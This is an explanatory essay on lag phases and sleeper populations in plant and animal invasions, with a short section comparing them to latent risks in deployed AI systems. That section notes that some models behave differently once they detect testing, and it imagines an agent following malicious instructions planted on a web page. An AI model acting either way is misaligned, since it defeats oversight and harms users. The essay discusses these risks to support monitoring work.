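# Delayed harm after release: lag phases in biological invasions and the monitoring of deployed AI systems

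## What is a lag phase, and what does it mean for a risk to be latent at release?

Brazilian peppertree (*Schinus terebinthifolia*) is an evergreen shrub or small tree from South America. Importers brought it to Florida in 1898, and gardeners planted it across the state. According to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, almost 60 years passed before the plant became invasive, meaning that it spread in large numbers through natural areas and did damage there. Manrique, Cuda and Overholt, in *Brazilian peppertree*, put the delay at perhaps 50 to 60 years and report that the tree has since invaded about 283,000 hectares of south and central Florida.

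Biologists call such a delay a lag phase. During this phase, a newly arrived species stays rare or local and usually looks harmless. Afterwards, its population grows or spreads clearly faster. Lag phases can last from a few years to many decades.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question. They test a system, release it to the public and watch what happens. A year without serious harm may mean that the system is safe, or only that the conditions for harm have not yet arisen.

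### The stages of an invasion

An invasion has four stages: arrival, establishment, spread and impact. A species arrives when people carry it, deliberately or by accident, into a region where it did not live before. The new population is established if it reproduces and sustains itself without further arrivals. The species then spreads into new places. The last stage, impact, covers harm to native species and to people.

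Most species fail at some step of the invasion process. An old rule of thumb held that about one in ten gets through each step. Spear, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations*, cite later estimates of up to 25% for plants and insects and 50% for vertebrates. Even so, a newly arrived plant will probably never cause trouble, which is partly why the exceptions are hard to identify.

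A delay can come before a species establishes, spreads or has an impact. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, found lags throughout the process, including cases in which an invader already present only later grew more aggressive and began to harm native species. He also counted the slow pace of early arrivals as a lag, since ships and other carriers once moved far fewer species than they do now.

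It is often unclear which stage was delayed, as with the peppertree in Florida. The US Forest Service dates its establishment outside cultivation to the 1950s. If so, the delay came before establishment, and garden trees founded no lasting wild populations for half a century. But UF/IFAS writes that birds and other animals were "surely" spreading the plant over long distances in the early 1900s. In that case, wild trees were multiplying long before anyone thought of them as a problem. The word "surely" shows that this is an inference, and it is still not known which account is correct.

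### Slow growth and delayed growth

Part of any delay comes from the arithmetic of population growth. A population that grows by a fixed percentage adds few individuals while it is small and many once it is large, so growth at a constant rate can look like a long pause followed by a sudden increase. Crooks called this an inherent lag.

Suppose that 10 plants escape from a garden and their number rises by 15% a year. After *t* years there are 10 × 1.15^*t* plants. Growing a thousandfold, to 10,000, takes ln(1,000) / ln(1.15), or about 49 years. After 25 years there are only about 330 plants. The count passes 1,000 after about 33 years, and the other 9,000 plants appear in the next 16. A botanist who first noticed the plants around year 35 might well describe three decades of dormancy followed by a sudden outbreak, but the growth rate never changed, so a graph of the logarithm of the count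 against time is a straight line.

Spread over land also has a built-in delay. Hawks explains it in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, summarizing a 1999 chapter by Crooks and Michael Soulé. In the standard model of dispersal, the edge of the occupied area moves outward by a constant distance each year, so the area grows with the square of time. A front that advances one kilometre a year encloses about 3 square kilometres after one year and 314 after ten.

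Crooks contrasted this with a prolonged lag, a delay longer than steady growth from a small start would explain. Something holds the population back until the invader or its environment changes. To recognise a prolonged lag, ecologists need an expected growth curve to compare with the real one. Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Population growth lags in introduced species*, built such curves for introduced deer, wild sheep and other hoofed mammals. They used lifespan, age at maturity and number of young to calculate how fast each population could have grown, and diagnosed a prolonged lag where the real one grew significantly more slowly. For most populations they had only two counts, one at release and one years later. They could therefore show that growth was slow but not that it later sped up, so a herd that grew slowly the whole time would also count as lagging.

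In *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens do not count the early part of exponential growth as a lag. They reason that the rate of spread depends on dispersal and population growth, so a real acceleration must come from a change in at least one of them. Neither changes in the garden example, so on their view those 10 plants and their descendants never had a lag phase. They also doubt, on statistical grounds, that true lags are as common as earlier studies had found.

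This is partly a disagreement about a word, but it matters because only a true change in growth rate needs a cause. Someone who thinks the rate changed in year 35 will look for whatever happened shortly before, perhaps a run of mild winters or a new road, and will probably find something. If mild winters really did speed up the plant's growth, managers can watch for them elsewhere. But if growth was steady all along, that explanation is wrong, as is any policy based on it, and the only useful step was to remove the plants early. A few good counts are also enough to project steady growth, whereas when something is holding a population back, there may be no sign of when that will end.

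### Sleeper populations and invasion debt

Some established populations would stay rare and harmless indefinitely in a stable environment but could become invasive if it changed. Spear and colleagues call these sleeper populations. Their main example is the spiny water flea, a tiny aquatic animal, in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. In September 2009, students on a class trip netted hundreds of them there. Scientists sampled the lake regularly, but nobody had recorded the species in it before. Researchers later concluded from spines in the lake sediment that the water flea had probably lived there for at least a decade. Their population model suggested that the unusually cold summer of 2009 triggered the outbreak.

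A population in an inherent lag needs no such event, since it will grow large with time alone. The term "sleeper" describes a population in one place, not a whole species. The spiny water flea, for example, was already a notorious invader elsewhere while it remained rare in Lake Mendota.

Invasion debt is the future spread and damage to which past introductions have already committed a region. In *Invasion debt*, Rouget, Robertson and colleagues (2016) divide it by stage of invasion into four parts: species still to be introduced, species still to become established invaders, land still to be invaded and impact still to come. The first part widens the older meaning, which covered only species already in the region. They estimated most of these parts for Australian acacias in South Africa, where 14 species were already invasive across about 245,000 square kilometres. Over the next 20 years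 they expected four more invasive species, another 62,000 square kilometres of invaded land and costs of about US$594 million. The estimate assumes that whatever is driving the invasions does not change. Similarly, the glossary entry *invasion debts* from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, defines the debt as what will follow "in the absence of any interventions", so action can still reduce it.

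Everts (2026) treats sleeper populations as a type of invasion debt in *Sleeper populations as insidious forms of invasion debt*. *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, by Sun, Everts and colleagues, attributes sleeper populations, lag phases and impact debt to a single gap between a species' officially recorded status and its actual risk. The word "debt" fits a steadily growing population better than a sleeper population. The growing population will cause damage on a rough schedule unless someone intervenes, while the sleeper population will do so only if a trigger occurs, which may never happen.

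With either kind of delay, a species is easiest to remove while it is scarce, which is also when the evidence of harm is weakest. Larkin (2011), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, calls this an "unfortunate paradox". The peppertree shows how expensive waiting can be. Manrique and colleagues report that a pilot project in Everglades National Park spent $640,000 to clear 24.4 hectares of it, and that restoring the entire 2,000-hectare tract would, by one calculation, take 20 years and $20 million. Felling a few garden trees in 1900 would have cost almost nothing, but nobody had a reason to do it then.

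Crooks advised managers to take a strictly precautionary approach, assuming that any invader could do harm and putting little trust in long periods of consistent behaviour. This approach is expensive. Spear and colleagues point out that managers can concentrate limited money on the worst cases because only a small fraction of populations turn harmful. Managers give up that advantage if they treat every population that has so far been harmless as dangerous, unless someone can identify which of these populations deserve attention.

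### AI systems and latent risk

In AI, a model is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings a developer has adjusted, by training it on data, until it produces useful output such as text or computer code. An AI system is a trained model together with the instructions, memory, tools and safeguards it is used with, so one model can be part of many systems, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot and a programmer's assistant. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions itself, such as searching the web, writing a program, running it and correcting the errors.

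Developers test their systems before release, mostly under controlled conditions. These tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different output on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. These limits explain the interest in post-deployment monitoring, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly to include any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial real use.

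A latent risk is a possibility of harm that exists at release but does not show under the conditions at the time. Its trigger condition is the change that turns it into harm, which can be a change in the system, its numbers or its surroundings. A sleeper population carries a latent risk. Only evidence can settle whether AI systems carry such risks for similar reasons, but the definition helps to separate three situations that look alike from outside.

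Sometimes a released organism or AI system cannot yet cause a particular harm because it lacks something the harm requires, and no change of circumstances would make up for it. A plant whose genes do not suit the local climate may be unable to spread until it acquires the right ones through mutation or a cross with another population. A chatbot that can only write text cannot delete a company's files, whatever its users type. If the company later gives it access to those files, the danger begins with that decision, and no test of the original system could have found it. The boundary is not always sharp, because the model may have tended towards careless commands from the beginning. In that case the risk was latent in the model, although the system could not yet cause the harm. Asking whether the later change supplied a missing ability or only brought out something already there helps distinguish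 the two cases.

In other cases harm is possible but nothing has triggered it yet. The water fleas in Lake Mendota needed only a cold summer. An agent that obeys any instruction it finds on a web page is in a similar state until someone plants a malicious instruction on a page it visits. The 10 garden plants also belong in this group, but their trigger is the size of their own populations, which time alone is enough to bring about. A test at release could in principle reveal this kind of risk if the testers tried the right conditions.

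Finally, harm may already be under way, with no further trigger needed, but go unnoticed because nobody has looked in the right place. A non-native form of common reed spread through North America while observers mistook it for the native reed, which belongs to the same species. Sun and colleagues write that the invasion became visible only after genetic work. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in a language its developer never reviews would be comparable.

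Each of these situations can produce a period without reported harm, and mistaking one for another can lead to the wrong response. Spear and colleagues describe such a mistake in California's handling of the medfly, a fruit pest. Officials responded to each local outbreak with an emergency campaign that reduced the flies below detectable levels. They then assumed the flies were gone and blamed the next outbreak on a new arrival from abroad, so they centred their policy on restricting international shipping. A closer analysis of where and when the flies appeared suggested that small populations had been living in the state all along, and shipping restrictions could do nothing about those.

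## How common are lags, and how long do they last?

To tell a real lag from steady growth, ecologists need to know how a population changed during its first decades. Hardly anyone counts a plant that early, because people don't notice that it is spreading until later. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct those years from records made for other purposes.

### Dating an invasion from dried plants

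For plants, most of these records come from herbaria, which are collections of pressed and dried plants, each labeled with the place and date of collection. Some collections go back centuries, and many are now searchable online. To reconstruct an invasion, researchers gather every dated specimen of a species from one region and plot the numbers against time. They assume that collectors pick up a plant more often as it becomes more common, so a long stretch with few specimens followed by a steep rise looks like a lag.

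Botanists never collected at a steady rate. The number of collectors changed greatly over time, and so did their interests. According to Hyndman and colleagues, some herbaria did not welcome weeds in some periods and deliberately collected introduced plants in others. Collectors also look harder for a plant once they hear that it is a threat, which makes its numbers seem to jump just when a lag is supposed to end.

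An increase in collecting can look like the end of a lag. Suppose that botanists collect 200 specimens of introduced plants a year for 50 years, and that 2 of the 200 always belong to the species of interest. Then the herbaria hire more staff, and botanists collect 2,000 a year, 20 of them of that species. The running total for the species takes 50 years to reach 100 and only ten more to reach 300. On a graph, the line bends sharply upwards, as it would at the end of a lag. But the species made up 1% of the specimens in every year, so the bend came from the extra collecting and there was no lag.

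Newer data have the same weakness. *Documenting biodiversity with digital data* compared herbarium specimens with photographs that the public uploads to iNaturalist. It found that in recent years there were far more photographs and photographers than specimens and collectors. Pooling the two kinds of record without correction would make many species appear to increase sharply at about the same time.

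Early records are also very scarce, because there were few collectors when many of today's worst invaders were establishing. If a database holds one specimen from 1880 and the next from 1940, a flat line between those dates fits perfectly, and a slow, steady rise might fit just as well, because there are no records in between. The plant from 1880 may even have died out, in which case the one from 1940 belongs to a new introduction.

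Finally, a specimen shows only that a plant had arrived by the time it was collected. The first Australian specimen of *Cakile edentula*, a seashore plant, is labelled "known there wild since 20 years". In South Africa, the first specimen of the grass *Nassella trichotoma* dates from 1952, but farmers had known the plant since before 1930. Larkin found a lag of only seven years for Siberian elm in northern Wisconsin and doubted that a long-lived tree could become invasive so fast. He suspected a "lag before the lag", between the tree's arrival and its first collection.

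A late first record makes a lag look shorter than it was, whereas sparse early collecting can make a lag look longer or appear where there was none. Estimates also depend on the sources used. Botany One's *New Modelling Reveals Opportunities to Blunt Plant Invasions* describes a 2022 study by Ni, who found longer lags than some recent work had. Ni suggested that other researchers had left out early reports in the literature and so had dated the start of the lags too late.

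### Fitting a bend to a running total

Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010) made the first systematic attempt to separate real lags from these artefacts. In *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, they studied 105 weeds in New Zealand. For each year, they divided the number of specimens of a weed by the number of specimens of all introduced plants, which removes the kind of false bend in the example above. They then calculated a running total of the yearly results.

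They reasoned that if botanists search at a constant rate for a population that is not changing, the total number of specimens will rise in a straight line. A lag should therefore appear as a straight line followed by a steeper curve. They fitted a line to the early years and one of four standard growth curves to the later ones, tried every possible year for the join, and kept the year that gave the smallest errors. If this two-part model fitted the data better than a single straight line, by enough to justify its extra complexity, they concluded that the weed had had a lag, lasting from the first specimen to the join.

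Nearly all the New Zealand weeds had a lag by this test. The average lag was around 20 to 30 years, and only 4% of the species had lags of more than 40 years. Larkin applied the method to plants that experts considered invasive or potentially invasive in three neighbouring regions of the upper Midwest of the United States. He treated each species in each region as a separate series, and 257 series had enough specimens (at least 15) to analyse. He found lags in 197 of them (77%), lasting from 3 to 140 years with an average of 47.

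A recent review, *The impacts of biological invasions*, still cites the range of 3 to 140 years and attributes it to "an analysis of 197 non-native plants". The analysis actually covered 197 series from at most 127 species, so it counted some plants two or three times.

Hyndman and colleagues raised several objections to the method, and the most serious concerns the running total. Ordinary regression assumes that the error in one data point is unrelated to the error in the next, but each point in a running total includes all the earlier counts. If a botanist collects ten extra specimens in 1920, every later total is ten too high. The points then lie along a smooth curve regardless of what the plant was doing, and this smoothness makes the regression's margins of error much too small. As a result, the regression finds a significant bend too often, a problem economists call spurious regression.

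The growth curves were also implausible. All four imply that the rate of collection jumps as soon as the lag ends. But a plant that has just begun to multiply faster is still rare, so at first collectors should find hardly more of it than before. The two curves that fitted best in most cases also level off, which would mean that collectors eventually stop collecting the plant. They could stop because they lost interest, but not merely because the plant had stopped spreading.

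A third objection is that the older method treats every year without a specimen as evidence that the plant was scarce, when it may only mean that no botanist visited the area that year.

The same caution applies to evidence against lags. Sahara mustard, a desert weed, first entered a US herbarium in 1927, and some authors thought it had stayed local until a boom in the 1980s. Winkler, Chapin and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion*, also expected to find a lag. They counted the squares of about one square kilometre that the plant had reached by each year and plotted the logarithm of the total. The points lay close to a straight line, as they would under steady exponential spread, and the authors concluded that there had been no detectable lag. However, they also used a running total and did not correct for changes in collecting,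 so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Counting year by year

Hyndman and colleagues proposed a model that uses each year's count separately:

*n*ₜ ~ Poisson(*N*ₜ × exp(*f*(*t*)))

Here *n*ₜ is the number of specimens of the species collected in year *t*, *N*ₜ is the number of specimens of all introduced plants collected that year, and exp(*f*(*t*)) is the species' expected share of *N*ₜ. Multiplying *N*ₜ by this share gives the expected count for the species. In the earlier example the share is 0.01 throughout, so the expected count is 2 when *N*ₜ is 200 and 20 when it is 2,000. The count rises tenfold, but *f* stays at ln(0.01), or about −4.6.

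The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of independent events varies by chance around its expected value. If the expected count is 2, the probability of finding no specimen is e^−2, or about 14%. If botanists collected only 20 introduced plants that year, the expected count falls to 0.2 and the probability rises to 82%. A year with no specimens is therefore weak evidence that the plant was rare when botanists were collecting few plants, and it has little effect on the model's estimates.

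The model represents the lag through *f*, which stays flat from the first record until some year and then follows a series of straight segments that may slope up or down. Because *f* is a logarithm, a straight upward slope means exponential growth. If *f* rises by 0.1 a year, the plant's share grows by about 10.5% a year. A computer chooses the number of segments and the turning points, which are the years in which the segments meet, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each added segment. A species counts as having had a lag if the best model has at least one turning point and *f* rises after the first.

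Hyndman and colleagues then reanalysed the New Zealand and Midwestern data.

| | New Zealand | Upper Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| Series analysed | 191 | 257 |
| Lag found by the older method | at least 95% | 77% |
| Lag found from yearly counts | 28% | 40% |
| Average length of these lags | 25 years | 33 years |
| Longest lag | 92 years | 86 years |
| Lag found if years without a specimen count as missing | 12% | 25% |

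Most of the lags disappeared. In New Zealand, every very long lag that failed the new test had rested on a single early specimen followed by decades with none. The results can still depend heavily on how the empty years are treated, as the last row of the table shows. *Holcus lanatus*, a pasture grass on New Zealand's South Island, has a lag of 92 years if those years count as real zeros and no significant lag if they count as missing. It has only 50 specimens, with a gap of more than six decades near the beginning, so we cannot tell from the data which result is right.

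Even a well-documented lag can be false. *Cakile maritima*, another seashore plant, has 603 records in Australia, a large number for an introduced species outside Europe. The model estimated a significant lag of 52 years, ending in 1949, and the result barely changed when years without records were treated as missing. Yet during those 52 years the plant was already spreading rapidly along the south coast of the continent. The number of specimens stayed very low, but they came from Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria, and mapping them would have shown the spread.

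The new method has weaknesses. Its first segment has to be flat, so the model can fit a plant whose share rose steadily from the beginning only by placing the turning point almost at the start. This may be why three of the Midwestern series had statistically significant "lags" of much less than a year. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also detect a false lag when a population grows very slowly. *N*ₜ is an imperfect measure of effort. Larkin found that introduced plants made up a growing proportion of all specimens in both of his databases. If introduced plants as a group are becoming more common, a species that spreads at the same pace as the rest keeps a constant share, and the model will not detect its growth.

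A non-significant result does not rule out a lag either, because many of the series are short and full of gaps, which would make a brief lag hard to detect. The true proportions could therefore be higher than 28% and 40%, or lower if some of the significant lags reflect changes in collecting. Still, the reanalysis shows that these data never supported the belief that nearly every invasive plant goes through a lag.

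### Nine regions compared

Two regional datasets give only limited support for a general figure. In *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024) applied the same model to plants with established populations in Australia, Great Britain, Ireland, Japan, Madagascar, South Africa, the United States and the two main islands of New Zealand. They began with 12,538 series and kept the 5,711 that had at least 15 usable records.

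The study found lags in 35% of these series. The proportion ranged from about a quarter on New Zealand's North Island to 40% in the United States. The lags lasted about 40 years on average, and lags of more than a century were uncommon: 13% in the United Kingdom, 9% in Australia and 5% in the United States. The study also compared the climates that plants occupied during and after their lags, but this is evidence about the causes of lags more than their frequency.

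The 35% applies only to plants that botanists have collected fairly often. More than half of the original series dropped out, many of them presumably because the plant is still rare, and some of those plants may be in a lag now. A plant with 15 records that has not yet begun to spread would count as having no lag, because the model can detect a lag only once it has ended. The figure is therefore the proportion of reasonably well-recorded plants whose lag is already over, and does not give the probability that a rare plant will stay rare.

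This blind spot also explains why plants that arrived later had shorter lags in both datasets that Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed. A plant first recorded in 1980 cannot yet have completed a lag of 60 years, so the pattern need not mean that invasions are speeding up. When Larkin used only species recorded before 1958, and only the first 50 years of data for each, the relationship disappeared.

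Survival analysis is a standard way to handle such unfinished cases. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and they count a patient who is still alive at the end of a trial as having survived at least that long, rather than leaving the patient out. In *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, Duncan (2021) applied this method to the time between a plant's introduction to Britain and its establishment in the wild. Duncan points out that more trade and gardening can increase the invasion debt by bringing in more species, but may also reduce it by shortening the delay.

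The longest reported lags rest on much weaker evidence than lags of several decades. The longest lag in the nine-region study is 320 years, for the sycamore in the United Kingdom, first recorded in 1613. Too few people collected plants in the seventeenth century for anyone to reconstruct the tree's numbers from their specimens. The longest Australian lag is 221 years, for *Nassella trichotoma*, the grass that South African farmers knew decades before botanists collected it. That lag starts from a record dated 1770, 18 years before the first British colony in Australia. The grass comes from South America, so the date is hard to believe.

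### Plantings in Berlin and Honolulu

Some researchers have avoided the problem of unknown arrival dates by studying plants that people introduced on purpose. Their results differ enormously.

Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?* ("Are non-native plant species a problem for conservation?"), studied introduced trees, shrubs and woody climbers in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg. Since 1780, 210 of these species had begun to spread there without human help. For the 184 he could date, the first spread came an average of 147 years after the first planting. He expected more species to start spreading and suggested that it might be only a matter of time before *Paulownia tomentosa*, an ornamental tree from East Asia, did so in Berlin. He added in a footnote that the first wild one was found on 7 October 1995, in Friedrichstraße.

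In *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, Daehler (2009) found delays about a tenth as long in Hawaii. From 1919 the botanist Harold Lyon planted hundreds of foreign species in the Manoa Valley near Honolulu to find trees that could reforest damaged land. He usually planted 6 to 30 of each and left them largely alone. From 1921 to 1950 he and his grounds manager searched the valley for seedlings and reported each year which species were escaping. Staff of the arboretum that grew out of the project continued to record escapes.

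Twenty-three of the planted species later became invasive pests. The woody ones first spread after 14 years on average, and the two herbaceous ones after 4 and 6 years. None of the 23 took longer than 22 years, although the records run for 89. The woody species need between 2 and 10 years to produce seed, so they started spreading soon after they were able to.

Both studies measured the time from first planting to first spread, so a difference in definition does not explain the gap between 147 years and 14. Climate probably explains part of it. Daehler notes that tropical plants can grow all year, while many of the late escapes in Europe were warmth-loving species that may not have been able to spread until conditions warmed. The planting sites also differed. Lyon put his plants into recovering vegetation next to semi-natural forest, whereas seeds from a tree in a Berlin garden might have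 had nowhere suitable to grow.

Estimates of a lag also depend on how closely people watch for escaped plants. Lyon looked for seedlings every year. In Europe, the evidence of an escape often comes from a flora, a book that lists the plants of a region. Decades can pass between one flora and the next, so a tree that escaped in 1850 may not appear in print until 1880. Such gaps can add decades to an estimate, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 130-year difference.

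The choice of species also affects the result. Kowarik counted every woody plant that had begun to spread, including those that did not last. In Berlin itself, 16% had died out again and another 53% had not established permanently. Daehler included only plants that became pests, which may spread quickly from the start. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025), a study of garden plants in New Zealand, supports this explanation. Using introduction dates from more than 130 years of nursery catalogues, it found that 340 of 1,395 ornamental species had established in the wild by 2020, after an average of 60 years. Species that invaded natural areas had shorter delays than the others, and how often nurseries had listed them for sale did not explain the difference.

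None of these planting studies measured a lag phase in the strict sense. Brändle and Brandl (2012), in *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation*, stress that Kowarik's delay ends with the first record in the wild, while most researchers measure the lag from about that point until rapid growth begins. In their table of 53 woody species in Germany, the delay before escape ranges from 29 years for black cherry to 415 for peach. A species that stays in orchards for four centuries has a long delay before establishment, but it has no wild population that could be growing slowly. Daehler's figures likewise would not show whether a Hawaiian tree that produced its first seedlings after 14 years then stayed local for decades.

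Kowarik's average and the 40-year figure from Robeck and colleagues describe delays at different stages of an invasion, so they should not be treated as estimates of the same thing.

### Can a plant's traits predict its lag?

A statistical model that could draw on all the species traits Larkin studied explained only about a third of the variation in lag length. He had hoped traits would help managers decide how long to observe a species before declaring it harmless. For instance, they could observe slow-maturing trees for longer if these reliably had longer lags than annual grasses. Several of his results went against expectation. Woody species had shorter lags than herbaceous ones, 42 years against 49 on average, and specialists that invade few habitats had shorter lags than generalists. These lengths also come from the older method, which makes the small differences between groups still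 less reliable.

Robeck and colleagues had far more data, but their results added little. Self-fertilising annuals were somewhat less likely to have a lag, and perennials made up 63% of the plants with lags longer than a century. But neither lifespan nor breeding system predicted how long a lag lasted. Across all nine regions combined, the lag lengths of closely related species were no more similar than expected by chance.

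Their most informative test used 1,292 species established in more than one region. Only 12% had a lag everywhere, 30% never had one, and 58% had a lag in some regions but not others. They conclude that for most species a lag depends more on the region than on the plant. They also suggest that species that never lag may be easier to identify, because they outnumber those that always lag.

A simple calculation casts doubt on that last suggestion. If every species had the same 35% chance of a lag in each region, whatever its traits, then 12% of species in two regions would lag in both, 42% in neither and 46% in only one. Of species in three regions, 4% would lag in all, 27% in none and 68% in some. A mixture of such groups would give a split much like the observed 12, 30 and 58. The comparison is rough, since some species had reached more than three regions, but it suggests that the "never"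 group may be larger than the "always" group simply because lags occur less than half the time. A plant's immediate spread in Australia may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in Japan.

The evidence shows that lags occur, that they can last for many decades, and that they affect a minority of the plants with enough records to judge. It does not establish how long a plant must go without spreading before it can be considered safe. Daehler proposed controlled field trials for valuable new plants whose risk is hard to judge on paper. A 25-year trial would have caught all 23 plants that later became pests in the Manoa Valley, but a trial of the same length in Berlin would have cleared every woody plant in Brändle and Brandl's table. These include black cherry, which escaped after 29 years and which German conservationists now spend considerable effort to control.

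## Can harm stay away until numbers pass a threshold?

The field trials that Daehler proposed have a weakness besides their length. Testers would plant only a few specimens of each species, and some species cannot multiply until many individuals live close together. A dozen plants might die out on a plot where several hundred would have spread.

In an Allee effect, named after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, growth per individual rises with population size while the population is small. In 1932 Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in water containing colloidal silver when they were in a group than when they were alone. An Allee effect could produce a true lag even by the strict standard of Hyndman and colleagues, because the growth rate itself changes, even if the climate and landscape stay the same.

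### How small numbers hold a species back

The causes differ between species. Most animals have to find a mate, and many plants need pollen from a neighbour. *Incest versus abstinence*, a study of wild radish, cites an experiment by Elam and colleagues on a closely related species. Plants in groups of 2 produced about a quarter as many seeds per flower as plants in groups of 20.

Other species defend themselves or feed as a group. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues (2009), in *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions*, give the example of pine sawfly larvae, which live in clusters and regurgitate resin when disturbed. This probably deters predators better when there are many larvae. The spruce bark beetle overwhelms a tree's defences by attacking in large numbers. Inspectors at US ports intercepted it 286 times between 1985 and 2001, but it had not established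 in North America. Tobin and colleagues think its need for mass attacks is probably an important reason.

A disadvantage of this kind does not always slow the growth of the whole population, because individuals in a sparse population also have more food and space, which may make up for the lost matings. If these benefits are not enough, the Allee effect can be weak or strong. Under a weak effect, a small population still grows, but more slowly than a larger one. A strong effect causes the population to shrink whenever it is below a threshold size.

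A weak effect can cause a lag by itself. Suppose the population of 10 garden plants described earlier grew by 3% a year until it reached 20, because few flowers received pollen, and by 15% a year after that. The first doubling would take about 23 years and each later one about five.

### The arithmetic of a strong effect

A common equation for the strong form is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

Here *N* is the number of individuals and dN/dt is its rate of change. *K* is the largest population the habitat can support, *A* is the threshold, and *r* scales the rate of change. When *N* is below *K*, the first bracket is positive, so the second determines whether the population shrinks or grows. The second bracket is negative when *N* is below *A* and positive when *N* is above it.

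If *r* = 0.1 a year, *K* = 1,000 and *A* = 50, the equation gives a population of 40 a growth rate of 0.1 × 40 × 0.96 × (−0.2), or about −0.77 individuals a year, so it loses roughly three individuals every four years. A population of 60 grows by 0.1 × 60 × 0.94 × 0.2, or about 1.13 individuals a year.

A strong Allee effect predicts that a population below the threshold will die out, so it does not alone explain why a species stays rare and then spreads. The population of 40 takes about 54 years to dwindle to a single plant, and for most of that time a botanist could easily mistake it for an invader in a lag phase. A population that starts at 51 does show a lag, since it takes about 34 years to reach 100 and only 7 more to reach 500. But very few introductions will start so close to the threshold.

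Repeated arrivals are a more plausible explanation. In this example, a population below the threshold never loses more than about 1.2 plants a year. If one new plant arrives each year, the population settles at about 14. If two arrive each year, it climbs from zero to the threshold in about 46 years and passes 500 less than 20 years later. A modest increase in imports could turn a plant that would otherwise stay rare into an invader, after a delay of nearly half a century.

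Chance can also carry a population past the threshold. The equation describes average growth, but real populations have good and bad years, and a few good ones in a row could lift a population from 40 to 55. Evolution can also free a sparse population from the effect, for instance if its plants become able to fertilise themselves.

How individuals are distributed across a region may matter more than their total number. Two hundred plants scattered across a county may all be too isolated to set seed, while 60 in one meadow thrive. The regional count then stays low until one cluster becomes dense enough to reproduce.

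### The spongy moth

Some of the best measurements of an Allee effect in an invader come from the spongy moth (*Lymantria dispar*), which older studies call the gypsy moth. Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French lithographer, brought its eggs to Massachusetts in 1869 and raised the caterpillars in his backyard, and some escaped. Between 1924 and 2008 the species stripped the leaves from more than 36 million hectares of US forest. Females of the North American population attract males by scent and cannot fly. Traps that give off a synthetic version of this scent catch males even where the moth is extremely rare, so researchers can study populations that would otherwise be too small to measure.

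Tobin and colleagues identify failure to find a mate as the main cause of the moth's Allee effect. In experiments they describe, researchers tied unmated females to trees and checked after 24 hours whether males had found them. Few females had mated where males were scarce, but almost all had where males were common. Timing makes the problem worse because males emerge slightly before females, and in a small, isolated colony many have wandered away by the time the females are ready.

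The other possible causes look weaker. Inbreeding is unlikely to matter much, because the whole North American population descends from a few egg masses and grew rapidly anyway. The caterpillars do not feed cooperatively. Mice eat many of the pupae, but it is still unclear how much this holds back new colonies.

Managers can eradicate a sparse population without killing moths directly, by making it even harder for them to find mates. They use aircraft to scatter plastic flakes that give off the female scent, so that males cannot find the real females.

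Field records agree with the experiments. In Washington State, where the moth has not established, traps revealed 192 possible colonies between 1974 and 1996. Of these, 162 died out without treatment, 123 of them within a year of detection. Tobin and colleagues compare the failure rates there with those in three regions at the edge of the moth's established range, measured from 1996 to 2003:

| Males per trap | Washington | Wisconsin | Illinois, Indiana, Ohio | West Virginia, Virginia, North Carolina |
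|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 80% | 21% | 49% | 36% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 18% | 44% | 32% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 13% | 33% | 26% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 11% | 28% | 23% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 7% | 18% | 17% |

Small colonies failed more often everywhere, but that does not prove an Allee effect, because bad luck also wipes out small populations more easily than large ones. The abrupt drop in Washington looks like a threshold, but it is based on few cases. None of the colonies with 7 to 10 males failed, so they must all be among the 30 that did not die out untreated. Near the established range, new arrivals may also have kept some small colonies going, which would help explain the lower failure rates there.

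More direct estimates compare trap catches in successive years. Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues, in *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*, found a threshold of about 17 males per trap. Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues, in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, defined the threshold as the density at which half of the populations hold steady or grow the following year. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 21 males per trapping area, and the moth spread faster where and when the threshold was low.

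The threshold can vary by place and year, even within one species. Walter, Grayson and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Variability in Allee Effects of Invading Gypsy Moth Populations*, used catches from 1996 to 2016 in 11 regions. With all years combined, two regions had no threshold, and in six it lay between 1.4 and about 12 males per trap. In the other three, most populations declined at every density, so no threshold could be measured. Results varied even more between years than between regions. Every region had years in which populations of all sizes tended to hold their numbers or grow. A colony of five males per trap could therefore be headed for extinction in one year but not in the next.

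*Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* (2011) tested whether a colony must occupy a large enough patch to persist, and found that both area and density affected persistence. The effect of area is consistent with the difficulty of finding mates, because a male can leave a small patch more easily than a large one.

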